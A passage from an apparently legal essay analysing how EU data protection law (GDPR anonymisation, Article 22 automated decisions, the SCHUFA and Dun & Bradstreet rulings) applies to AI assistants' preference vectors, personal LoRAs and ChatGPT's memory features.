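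Marta's provider must therefore tell her about outside recipients of her data, or at least the categories of recipients, even if it removes her name first. It would help the provider little to argue that it collected only her chats and choices and computed the vector itself, because Article 14 of the GDPR imposes a similar duty for data that a controller did not collect from the person. In *Másdi* (C-169/23, 2024), the Court of Justice treated data that a controller generates itself as falling under that article.

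### One vector, four holders

The most detailed official reading of the SRB judgment so far is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the EDPB accepted comments on it until 30 October. In the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context so that they can be treated differently, even if nobody knows their name. In one of the EDPB's examples, an advertising company receives only pseudonyms, which websites have derived from the technical features of visitors' devices. Those visitors are identifiable to the company because it uses the pseudonyms to follow them from site to site and choose their adverts.

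On that definition, the assistant's own provider would still hold personal data if it deleted Marta's name and email address and kept only an account number and a vector, because its software would still use the number to fetch her weights and select her answers. The provider would also remain the controller.

Suppose a cloud host stores the table of vectors as the provider's processor and has no key. In the EDPB's view, the SRB judgment does not make the vectors anonymous in the host's hands. The EDPB reasons that a body processing data on another's behalf must adopt the other's perspective, so whatever is personal data for the provider is also personal data for the host. Otherwise controllers could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing, which the rules on processors are meant to prevent. The host must therefore keep the data secure and have a proper contract with the provider.

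This is sensible policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the judgment. Deloitte was also working for the SRB, yet the Court considered the comments from Deloitte's position. This may be because Deloitte acted as an independent valuer. The EDPS had based an argument on Deloitte's contract with the SRB, but the Court found it unnecessary to examine that argument. In practice the disagreement may seldom matter, because a cloud company often hosts the provider's account records too. Unless the provider has encrypted those records and kept the decryption key, the host could match codes to names itself.

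A university researcher who receives the vectors with codes in place of names, and decides independently what to study, is in a better position than the host. The EDPB judges such a recipient from the recipient's own perspective, and gives the example of a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent institute. If the researcher cannot get the key and has nothing to compare the vectors with, the vectors are probably anonymous for her, and her university owes Marta no duties under the GDPR. If she can identify people, the university will usually be the controller for the study.

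The provider's contract with the researcher would probably forbid her to identify anyone. The EDPB gives such clauses limited weight. It does not regard a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it, and it warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive. What the researcher receives along with the vectors matters more. If the file also contains Marta's questions, and one of them mentions her street and employer, removing Marta's name does little to prevent the researcher from identifying her.

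The provider keeps its own obligations when it shares the file. Removing names is processing and needs a legal basis. If the vectors reveal political opinions, the provider also needs an exception under Article 9. Even a file without codes may not be anonymous for the provider, because it still has the original table. If no other user has exactly Marta's numbers, the provider can search for those numbers in the researcher's file and find her row.

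The fourth place to keep a vector is Marta's phone. The GDPR does not apply to an individual's processing "in the course of a purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)), so Marta has no duties under it when she uses an assistant that has learned her tastes. The exemption also covers what the phone stores about other people, such as her sister's views on immigration, as long as she keeps it to herself. The Court of Justice interprets the exemption narrowly. It did not cover a Swedish woman who had written about her fellow parish workers on a public web page (*Lindqvist*, C-101/01, 2003) or a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, C-212/13, 2014). Marta would lose the exemption if she published her sister's profile, or if she were a solicitor and used the assistant for notes on clients.

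The exemption covers Marta but not the company that supplies the software. According to recital 18 of the GDPR, the law still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. It is less clear whether the company is a controller when the vector never leaves the phone. In *IAB Europe* the Court held that a body can be a joint controller (one that decides on the processing together with others) without access to any of the data, if it influences the processing for its own purposes. The supplier of an on-device assistant has considerable influence, because it decides what the software infers, how long the software keeps the result and what the result affects.

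But a company that sells a spreadsheet program also decides how it works, and nobody considers that company the controller of its customers' household budgets. Whether the phone company is a controller probably depends on whose purposes the processing serves. If the phone sends nothing back and the vector only helps Marta get answers she likes, the company seems to have no purpose of its own beyond selling a useful product. If the phone uploads a backup, reports usage statistics or favours sponsored answers, the company has purposes of its own and is much more likely to be a controller. The Court of Justice has not decided such a case. Without a controller, Marta would have nobody to send an access request to, although the file would still be on her phone.

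### How many people share a vector

The researcher's position depends partly on whether a vector belongs to only one person. Suppose a developer uses ten coordinates and rounds each to one of three levels (against, neutral, in favour). This gives 3^10 = 59,049 possible vectors. If a million users were spread evenly over them, each vector would belong to about 17 people, and almost certainly no user would have a unique vector.

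Twenty coordinates allow 3^20 possible vectors, or about 3.5 billion. The chance that a particular user shares her vector with anyone else is roughly a million divided by 3.5 billion, or 0.03%, so all but about 290 of the million users would have a unique vector.

Real opinions are correlated, so they are not spread evenly. Someone who wants more cycle lanes probably also wants fewer cars in the centre. If the twenty coordinates formed ten pairs, and the two in each pair always agreed, the second coordinate in each pair would add no information, and 59,049 vectors would again be in use, with 17 people sharing each.

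Correlations are usually looser than that. Suppose the second coordinate of each pair matches the first for 80% of users and takes each of the other two levels for 10%. A user whose coordinates match in all ten pairs shares her vector with about two other people on average. A user with one mismatched pair has about an 80% chance of having a unique vector, and a user with three almost certainly has one. Of the million users, about 85% would still have a unique vector. Those who lose anonymity are mainly people with unusual combinations of views, such as a committed environmentalist who opposes cycle lanes.

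Rounding matters as much as the number of coordinates. With three levels per coordinate, six coordinates, about as many as Shenfeld and colleagues found useful in one dataset, give only 729 possible vectors, or about 1,370 people per vector. But software normally stores weights with many decimal places. If each of the six weights could take any value from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.01, there would be about four quadrillion possible vectors, and practically every user's would be unique. A provider could therefore make users much harder to re-identify by rounding vectors before sharing them, though the vectors would be somewhat less accurate. The EDPB similarly says in its draft that re-identification is more likely to succeed on individual records with many attributes and a high level of detail.

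### Why a unique record may still be anonymous

Recital 26 of the GDPR lists singling out among the means of identification, but under the EDPB's draft a unique vector is not automatically personal data. The draft treats data as safely anonymous if they meet three criteria: no record has a unique combination of attributes, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual. A dataset that fails one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but it needs further analysis, in particular of whether someone could use the isolated record to single out a person.

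A researcher may notice that row 4,117 is the only one that combines strong environmental views with dislike of cycle lanes. She cannot write to the person, refuse them anything or show them a different answer, because she does not know who they are. She would need a second source that contained the same information alongside a name, or some way of recognising the person when they turned up. The EDPB considers linking unlikely where the information exists nowhere else and is not correlated with similar information about the same person, and it gives the example of answers to an opinion survey without demographic details. A preference vector may be similar, because another company's vector for Marta would use different dimensions and the two would not match number for number.

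The provider is in the opposite situation. It cannot escape data protection law by showing that 17 people share Marta's vector, because it finds her through her account and then treats her differently. Sharing a vector with others protects people from identification only if the holder has nothing but the vector.

Data that are anonymous in this sense can still affect people. In an example from the EDPB, a bank learns from anonymised old loan records that people with certain attributes tend not to repay, and marks down a new applicant who has them. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but the old records stay anonymous because they contain nothing about him. A researcher could likewise learn from anonymous vectors which arguments work on environmental voters, and an assistant could try those arguments on Marta. Akil (2026) argues in *Personalization Beyond Convenience* that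 the GDPR's safeguards do not sufficiently address personalisation that shapes people's choices without relying solely on personal data. The SRB judgment probably widens that gap a little, since it lets more holders treat their copies as anonymous.

### What experimenters have recovered from lists of numbers

Under *Breyer*, the means of identification include any technique a holder is reasonably likely to use, so it matters how much someone can extract from numbers that look meaningless. The best-studied case is the text embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that a neural network computes from a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so an assistant can store an embedding of each memory entry and use it to find the entries relevant to a new question.

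Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, trained a model that recovered between 50% and 70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding alone. They could also tell who had written a text after training on a handful of labelled embeddings per author.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues went much further in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their software guesses the hidden text, computes the embedding of that guess, compares it with the target embedding and revises the guess, repeating this many times. It reproduced 92% of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of a word). In a test on hospital notes with invented patient names inserted, it recovered 89% of the full names. The method needs access to the network that made the embeddings, but many such networks are public or available for a small fee.

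A host that stores only the embeddings of Marta's memory entries should therefore assume that it holds the sentences themselves. "Avoids meat for ethical reasons" would not identify anyone if it leaked, but an entry about her sister's job in Ghent might. The EDPB observes that most documented attack techniques now run in a reasonable time on ordinary hardware, and it expects AI agents to make them even easier to run. Holders that rely on attacks being difficult will have to repeat their assessment as attacks get easier.

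A preference vector with six or even twenty numbers can reveal traits, although it cannot contain sentences in this way. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) collected the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. They compressed each person's Likes into a short list of numbers, usually 100, and fitted a regression to predict what the volunteers had said about themselves. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model told them apart correctly 85% of the time. It was right 82% of the time for a Christian and a Muslim, and 88% for a gay man and a straight man. Few of the Likes used in the predictions referred openly to any of these traits.

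The compressed Likes resemble a preference vector more closely than text embeddings do, since both summarise what a person has chosen. They contained more numbers and drew on more choices than the vectors that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted from 15 answers, so inferences about Marta would probably be less accurate. The study also shows how much can be inferred about a person, but not who the person is, since learning that row 4,117 probably belongs to a Democrat would bring a researcher no closer to a name.

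Narayanan and Shmatikov tested that last step in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), which the EDPB cites in its draft. Netflix had published film ratings from about 500,000 subscribers without their names. The researchers calculated that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and the dates to within two weeks could identify that subscriber's record 99% of the time. They then compared the file with public reviews on the film site IMDb and found two subscribers whose records matched with high confidence. The matching worked because the individual ratings and dates also existed elsewhere. Giving researchers Marta's vector together with the choices behind it would create a dataset quite like Netflix's, so a provider removes most of the risk by withholding the choices.

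### Weights tuned to one person

A personal LoRA, the small set of extra weights that adapts a model to one user, is harder to classify because its numbers take effect only inside a model. The EDPB considered model weights in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A developer who claims anonymity has to show that two risks are insignificant, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, and that someone could obtain such data through ordinary questions, on purpose or by accident. The EDPB wants national authorities to assess these claims case by case.

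Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that some language models are themselves personal data. They cite evidence that models memorise some of their training text, with estimates of the share memorised word for word ranging from 0.1% to 10%. They argue that this text need not be readable in the weights, just as a face need not be visible in the raw bytes of a JPEG file. If someone can extract the information by reasonable means, they conclude, storing, sharing or fine-tuning the model counts as processing personal data, and the people concerned have rights of access, correction and deletion against whoever controls the model.

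Denmark's data protection authority took the opposite view in 2023, as did Hamburg's in 2024. As Nolte and colleagues describe it, the Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregate results. The Hamburg authority argued that weights record statistical relationships between tokens and do not store information about anyone. This describes most of what a general model contains fairly well, but it is harder to apply to passages the model can recite. A report that quoted its respondents by name would not be anonymous just because the rest of it was averages.

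One argument on the other side has also weakened. Nolte and colleagues compare data in weights to pseudonymised data, which they treat as personal data regardless of who holds them. The Court of Justice rejected that premise in the SRB case later the same year. Their conclusion may still hold for a company that can extract the data, but they would now have to show this separately for each holder.

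Researchers can measure how much a model retains about a given person. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 models on facts about 200 people. He phrased each fact, such as someone's profession, in several ways and compared the probability the model gave to the true version with the probabilities it gave to false ones. He counted the fact as learned if the true version was the most probable. Larger models had learned more, and models had learned more about people with a bigger presence on the web. The same model may therefore contain personal data about a politician and nothing recoverable about Marta.

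Much of this dispute does not arise for a LoRA trained on one user's messages, because an aggregate report about one person is just a report about that person. The EDPB also said in its 2024 opinion that a model cannot be anonymous if its developer designed it to provide personal data about the people it was trained on. It gave the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice to imitate that voice. A LoRA that makes an assistant reproduce Marta's writing style or preferences is very similar.

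A test in the EDPB's 2026 draft leads to the same result. An assessor can check whether an inference about someone really comes from their data by comparing the output made with their records to the output made without them. In a system with a million users, retraining the scoring function φ without Marta's data would hardly change its scores, so φ contains almost no information about her in particular. But removing Marta's data from her own LoRA would leave nothing to train it on.

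The provider that stores this LoRA under Marta's account therefore holds personal data, and a researcher who received it without a name would have to be more cautious than with a vector. The vector's six weights can express only a few broad tendencies, but a LoRA has thousands of weights for every layer it modifies, and one trained on her emails might have learned the name she signs with. The researcher could check by attaching the LoRA to the base model and applying Staufer's method, or by asking the model to write an email and reading the signature.

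## SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet: when a profile becomes an automated decision

A provider that holds Marta's preference vector as personal data may still use it to evaluate her. The GDPR's general rules permit profiling, but the provider needs a legal basis, must tell her about the processing, and may use only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Article 22, which the EU has not amended so far, is stricter and prohibits automated decisions with serious effects unless one of three exceptions applies.

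### Profiling without an automated decision

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018) explain the difference. The Working Party, which was made up of national authorities, was the EDPB's predecessor, and the Court of Justice still relied on the guidelines in 2025.

A speed camera system that fines every driver it catches makes automated decisions without profiling anyone. If the size of the fine depends on a driver's habits over several months, the system also profiles drivers. A bank profiles a mortgage applicant when its software calculates a credit score, but Article 22 does not apply if an employee weighs other facts too and makes the decision.

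A company that relies on legitimate interests to profile people must balance its interests against theirs. The Working Party considers how detailed and comprehensive the profile is, how it affects the person, and what safeguards the company has. A label such as "interested in English literature" is easier to justify on those criteria than a year's record of Marta's opinions. Legitimate interests, however strong, cannot justify a decision that falls under Article 22.

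A provider also cannot avoid Article 22 because it calculated the vector itself. In *Tell me something new*, Custers and Vrabec (2024) examined which kinds of data each GDPR right covers. They concluded that several rights do not extend to inferred data or profiles, but that the rights to object and not to be subject to automated decisions cover both.

### What counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies banks and other companies with scores. Each score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but treated the individual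 factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice said that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

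The Court interpreted "decision" broadly. Under Recital 71 of the GDPR, a decision "may include a measure". The Court held that calculating a score can itself be a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The Court was concerned that treating only the bank as the decision-maker would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. OQ would then have a right to an explanation that nobody could give her. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, although it is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, so a company breaks it even if the person never complains.

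### Human involvement

Article 22 does not apply if a human really makes the decision. According to the Working Party, that person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies whatever the software produces does not count.

Uber drivers went to court in the Netherlands after the company deactivated their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that the deactivations were based solely on automated processing, as the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports.

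After *SCHUFA*, a company that produces a score may be making an automated decision even if a bank employee handles the application. The Court found the second condition met because SCHUFA's own scoring was automated profiling, and it did not examine how bank employees handled applications. What employees do with the score therefore matters mainly as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on it. If they often overrule the score, it may no longer count as a decision.

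### Legal and similarly significant effects

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract, denying child benefit or refusing entry to a country. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. The Working Party thinks the effect must be comparable in weight to a legal one, and looks for decisions that could do at least one of the following:

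- significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on the person;
- in the most extreme cases, exclude the person or discriminate against them.

Its examples are decisions about credit, health services, jobs and university admission.

Targeted advertising usually falls below this threshold. The Working Party's example is an advertisement for a mainstream online fashion shop, shown to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. Advertising can meet the threshold if the advertiser tracks people across websites and devices, goes against their expectations, delivers the advertisement in an unusual way or exploits a known vulnerability. For example, someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans may take one out and fall further into debt. Personalised prices can also have a significant effect if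 they are high enough to prevent someone from buying a product.

These examples suggest a high threshold, but the sums involved need not be large. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned the refusal of a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month, and the Austrian courts treated the credit assessment behind the refusal as automated decision-making. The Court of Justice did not consider whether such a small contract was significant enough, because the Austrian judges had not asked.

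### Exceptions and safeguards

A company may make an Article 22 decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The Working Party interprets "necessary" strictly, so the contract exception fails if a less intrusive method would work as well. It accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to produce a shortlist.

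A company that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide safeguards of its own. Recital 71 adds that such decisions should not concern children. The Working Party advises that, as a rule, companies should not use the exceptions to make such decisions about children, though it does not read the recital as an absolute ban.

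For decisions based on special category data, the company needs one of the three exceptions and also either explicit consent to the use of those data or a law that permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. No such law is likely to cover a commercial assistant. If Marta's provider based a decision on "Votes on environmental grounds", it would therefore need her explicit consent, even if the decision were necessary for her contract.

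### Four uses of Marta's profile

When Marta asks about traffic in the old centre, the chatbot chooses answer A because of her environment weight. The choice is solely automated because no employee is involved, and it may also be a decision. The EDPB (2025) published draft guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The interplay between the GDPR and DSA*, the EDPB thinks showing a user particular content through a recommender system could count as a decision under Article 22.

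The chatbot's choice normally does not meet the third condition, because Marta only reads a somewhat different answer and can ask for the opposing view. A change of tone affects her even less. But if her memory profile showed that she was behind on her rent, and the assistant used this to find the most persuasive argument for an expensive loan, the case would resemble the Working Party's example of loan advertising.

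An assistant that ranks job offers for Marta is harder to classify than software that ranks candidates for employers, because it doesn't reject anyone on an employer's behalf. Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025) explains that if a recommender system shortlists candidates and one of them challenges the result, a human must meaningfully review it, because the candidate could miss an interview and perhaps a job.

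Suppose it compares 200 vacancies with her profile. If it shows all 200 in a new order, she can scroll down, and the effect is probably too small. If it shows only ten and leaves out a well-paid engineering post at an airline because of her environmental views, she may have lost a real opportunity. Her own choice among the ten is a weak safeguard, since she cannot reconsider a vacancy she doesn't know about.

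*SCHUFA* is a partial analogy for Marta's case. If she applies only for jobs on the list, she relies on the ranking about as heavily as the bank relied on the score. But the bank was deciding about OQ, whereas Marta is deciding for herself, so a court could reasonably hold that the assistant had only given her advice. Her case would be stronger if she had asked for all suitable vacancies and the provider had not told her that the software removed some based on her values.

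The third use is an agent that shops for her. Marta tells it to replace her walking boots for less than €150, and it orders a pair without asking her again. She now owes the seller money, which is a legal effect, and no human chose the boots. It is unclear whether she is "subject to" a decision at all. The provider can argue that the purchase is her own act, carried out with a tool, like a standing order at a bank. She can reply that she asked for boots and that the provider's software chose the pair using the provider's profile of her. Neither *SCHUFA* nor *Dun & Bradstreet* concerned software acting for the person herself.

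If Article 22 applies, the contract exception probably covers the purchase, because Marta signed up for a service that buys things automatically. She would still have the right to contest the purchase with a human. The provider could avoid most of these problems by having the agent show her the boots and wait for approval, since she would then make the decision.

An agent's refusal to buy something usually has too little effect to meet the third condition, because the user can go to the shop herself. A refusal to renew her health insurance could meet it if she found out only after the policy had lapsed. An agent that rejected leather boots because of the entry about meat might be using a philosophical belief. If the refusal also had a significant effect, the provider would need her explicit consent for that use.

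The fourth use is the closest to *SCHUFA*. The provider calculates how well Marta's values fit a company's culture, or how cautious she is, and sends the score to an employer or insurer. If the recipient draws strongly on the score, the calculation itself counts as a decision by the provider. Losing a job or insurance cover is a significant effect, so all three conditions are met. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the Hamburg authority made a similar comparison on the day of the judgment, between credit agencies and AI systems that do preparatory work for other people's decisions.

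The Court did not say how strongly a recipient must rely on a score. Suppose an employer interviews 60 of every 100 applicants with a high values score but only 3 of every 100 with a low one. That employer resembles the bank in *SCHUFA*. If the figures were 40 and 35, the score would seem to be a minor factor. Even a large gap could mislead, because low-scoring applicants might also have weaker CVs. It would be better to give recruiters the same applications with and without the score and count how often their decisions change.

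The provider would struggle to find an exception. Marta's contract is for an assistant, and the provider can perform it without scoring her for employers. A values score is also likely to reveal political or philosophical beliefs, which would by itself rule out the contract exception. That leaves explicit consent, which must be freely given, and it is doubtful that hers would be if refusing meant losing the chance of a job. The employer or insurer has separate duties under Article 22 if it makes the final decision without meaningful human involvement.

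### Whether small effects add up

A single answer about traffic will hardly ever have a significant effect. But Marta's provider may use the same vector to choose what she reads about politics every day for ten years. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 allows a court to consider the effects of all those choices together.

Akil argues that personalisation may contribute to a significant effect if it meaningfully influences people's access to information or their capacity to decide. The Working Party's criteria support her, since they include effects on someone's behaviour or choices and prolonged effects, which may build up slowly. *SCHUFA* also supports her, because calculating one number counted as a decision even though its effects came later, through the acts of others. A court could likewise treat fitting the vector as the decision and the thousands of selected answers as its effects.

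The Uber litigation shows how repeated small acts can matter, since one ride is worth little to a driver but the allocation of all rides largely determines what the driver earns. In 2021 an Amsterdam court found that drivers had not adequately shown why the software that matched them with passengers had a legal or significant effect (EU Law Analysis, 2021). On appeal two years later, the judges treated ride allocation, fare calculation and driver rating as automated decisions.

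Meta disagreed in its response to the EDPB's draft guidelines, arguing that Article 22 is a narrow rule for decisive acts with serious consequences, such as refusing credit or essential medicines, and that the EDPB is misapplying it to the ordinary output of recommender systems. Meta reads *SCHUFA* as excluding preparatory analysis from the article unless a third party's decision depends on it. Meta has a commercial interest in this position, but the Working Party also wrote that Article 22 covers only serious effects and that most targeted advertising falls outside it.

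The practical consequences also favour Meta. If all long-term personalisation fell under Article 22, providers would need an exception for every personalised feed and would have to offer human review of its contents. Such review would probably achieve little for content like a vegetarian recipe. The DSA provides a more suitable remedy by requiring the largest online platforms and search engines to offer a version of their recommender systems that does not use profiling. Chatbot users do not necessarily have that option, because the rule does not cover other services.

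How far tailored answers shift Marta's views depends largely on whether their effects last. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer raises her support for a car-free centre by 0.1 percentage points, and that she reads five a week. If nothing fades, her support rises by 26 points in a year, which would be a substantial change in her political views. If half of the accumulated effect fades every week, the increase levels off at about one point, which would be too small for anyone to notice.

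After *SCHUFA*, the textual argument that Article 22 requires one decisive act looks fairly weak to me, but proof is still difficult.

A driver can produce bank statements, but Marta would have to show what she would have believed without the vector. Akil accepts that the harms of personalisation are often hard to detect and prove, and that some fall on society as a whole. Article 22 protects individuals, so a general decline in public debate would not be enough.

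### What explanation a person can demand

Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, along with its significance and likely consequences. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company turned down a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford €10 a month. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information indicating that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already complied,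 and CK sued again.

The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the surrounding year, calculated by the same rule, so she could check its explanation.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let her see which of her data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her personal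 data would have changed the result.

This goes further than the Working Party's guidelines, which called for general information about the factors and their overall weight rather than an explanation of a particular decision. The Court linked the explanation to the right to contest a decision, a right that is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for the decision. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the financial services industry in March 2025 that a general description would probably no longer suffice. The explanation has to address the individual's case, and companies that fail to provide one risk a fine.

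Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company cannot decide for itself whether trade secrecy justifies withholding information. It must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies to information about other people, such as the scores on the expert's list. An Austrian law that generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

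The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had likewise refused to let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a court later found Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet* covers decisions under Article 22. Marta could therefore demand this explanation if her provider sold an employer a values score that was decisive in the employer's decision, but probably not if the chatbot only changed its tone. For ordinary profiling, the Working Party recommends giving similar information as good practice, and Marta can still ask for a copy of her data.

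### Explaining a preference vector

Suppose an employer uses Marta's vector to reject her, or a court decides that the choice between the two traffic answers falls under Article 22. The provider could send her w = (−0.5, 1.2, 2.0) and the formula for σ, which would be complete and correct but would not be an adequate explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet*.

For the traffic answers, a useful explanation would begin with the data the provider used to estimate her preferences, which were her choices between pairs of answers and not, for example, her age or address. It would then give the main reason for the result, which is that answer A's higher score on environment, a value the system had learned to weight heavily for her, outweighed its lower score on liberty.

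The provider could also calculate what would have changed the result. With her other weights unchanged, the total for answer A is −0.6 plus her environment weight, so B would have won if that weight had been below 0.6 instead of 2.0. Her liberty weight would have had to rise from 1.2 to more than 4. A smaller change in the environment weight would have reversed the result, so she would know to dispute that estimate.

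Marta never chose a weight, though, so the provider should explain these figures in terms of the choices she did make. It can change some of her recorded choices, refit the vector and see when the result changes. It might then tell her that she preferred the greener answer in 11 of 15 comparisons, and that B would have come first if she had done so in only six. Refitting a vector this small takes very little computing power.

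If the software learned its dimensions without labels, the provider has no "environment" weight to mention. It could instead show her a few pairs of answers that her vector ranks differently from the average user's, and she could say whether the pattern describes her.

The explanation must concern the record the system actually used. A readable memory profile listing Marta's preference for balanced answers would not explain a choice made using a vector that favours one side, much as CK's good credit rating did not explain why she was refused. Asking the chatbot for its reasons would not work either. In a system that ranks finished answers, the language model never receives the vector, so anything it wrote about the choice would be a guess.

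The effect of a memory entry is easier to explain, because the provider can delete the entry from the prompt, run the question again and compare the answers. It can make the same comparison with and without a personal LoRA. That would show Marta what the LoRA changes, but not which of her messages caused the change. To find the messages responsible, the provider might have to retrain the LoRA without some of them, which takes more computation.

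The scoring function φ is unlikely to be Marta's personal data, and the provider would probably claim it as a trade secret. But the Court of Justice said that the "logic involved" can include the use of other data alongside personal data, so the provider would still have to explain what φ contributed to the result. It could do this with examples and alternative results, which would reveal little about how φ works. If Marta argued that these were too vague to let her contest the decision, the provider would have to show φ to the authority or a court, which could check the explanation without disclosing φ to her.

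## ChatGPT's memory: what it stores and how it came to Europe

Preference vectors like Marta's come mostly from research papers, but ChatGPT's memory is a product in everyday use that stores ordinary sentences about what people want and believe. OpenAI has built three versions since 2024, which differ in who decides what to keep and how much of it the user can inspect.

### Saved memories

OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of users in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something specific or let it pick up details by itself. OpenAI's examples of these details were harmless, such as a teacher's preference for 50-minute lessons and a toddler's love of jellyfish.

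In a blog post named after OpenAI's announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the programmer Simon Willison used the instructions that ChatGPT receives to explain how its memory works. OpenAI had given the model a tool called "bio" for saving sentences to use in later conversations.

Users can read these entries in a list, delete them one at a time or all together, or turn the feature off. Since September 2024, ChatGPT has shown a notice when it updates the list. Deleting a chat does not delete any memory made from it, or vice versa. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says the company may keep logs of deleted entries for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

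OpenAI may also train its models on saved memories if the user leaves the setting for model improvement on. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT has used saved memories since April 2025 when it writes queries for outside search companies. If Marta's assistant were ChatGPT and she asked for a restaurant in Ghent, it could include the word "vegetarian" in the query it sends to another company.

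### Insights from past chats

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations as well as on the list. OpenAI called the new material "insights" that ChatGPT gathers from earlier chats. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming* explains that this was the first version of "dreaming", a background process that selects memories from the chat history without the user having to ask.

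These insights were harder to inspect than saved memories. PrimeTel's *ChatGPT will remember everything about you, but not in Europe yet* quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying that the settings did not show them in the same way. A user could ask ChatGPT what it remembered, or turn off "Reference chat history", but she had no list of the insights. If she turns that setting off, OpenAI schedules the derived information for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats themselves. She can keep her saved memories with the setting off, but she cannot let ChatGPT use past chats with saved memories off.

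This design makes possible conclusions like the sentence about Marta's vote, which rests on several conversations rather than a single remark. If ChatGPT stored that sentence as a saved memory, Marta would get a notice and an entry she could delete, but if it stored the sentence as an insight, it might affect the answers she gets for months before she thought to ask about it.

In January 2026, ChatGPT began showing paying users which past chats it had used for an answer. In May, OpenAI extended these "memory sources" to include saved memories and custom instructions on all consumer plans. For paying users, it also added library files and connected Gmail accounts. OpenAI warns that the sources shown may not include everything that shaped an answer.

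### The June 2026 design

Until June 2026, dreaming only supplemented the list of saved memories. OpenAI then released a version meant to work on its own, because saved memories tended to become outdated. This background process combines information from many conversations and revises it as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can return to the old list where OpenAI offers the choice.

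The user sees only the high-level summary, where she can type a correction or highlight a passage and correct it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but does not delete the source. With another option, she can switch memory off and erase the memories that the summary displays in one step. Her chats remain, however, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if she turns memory back on. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

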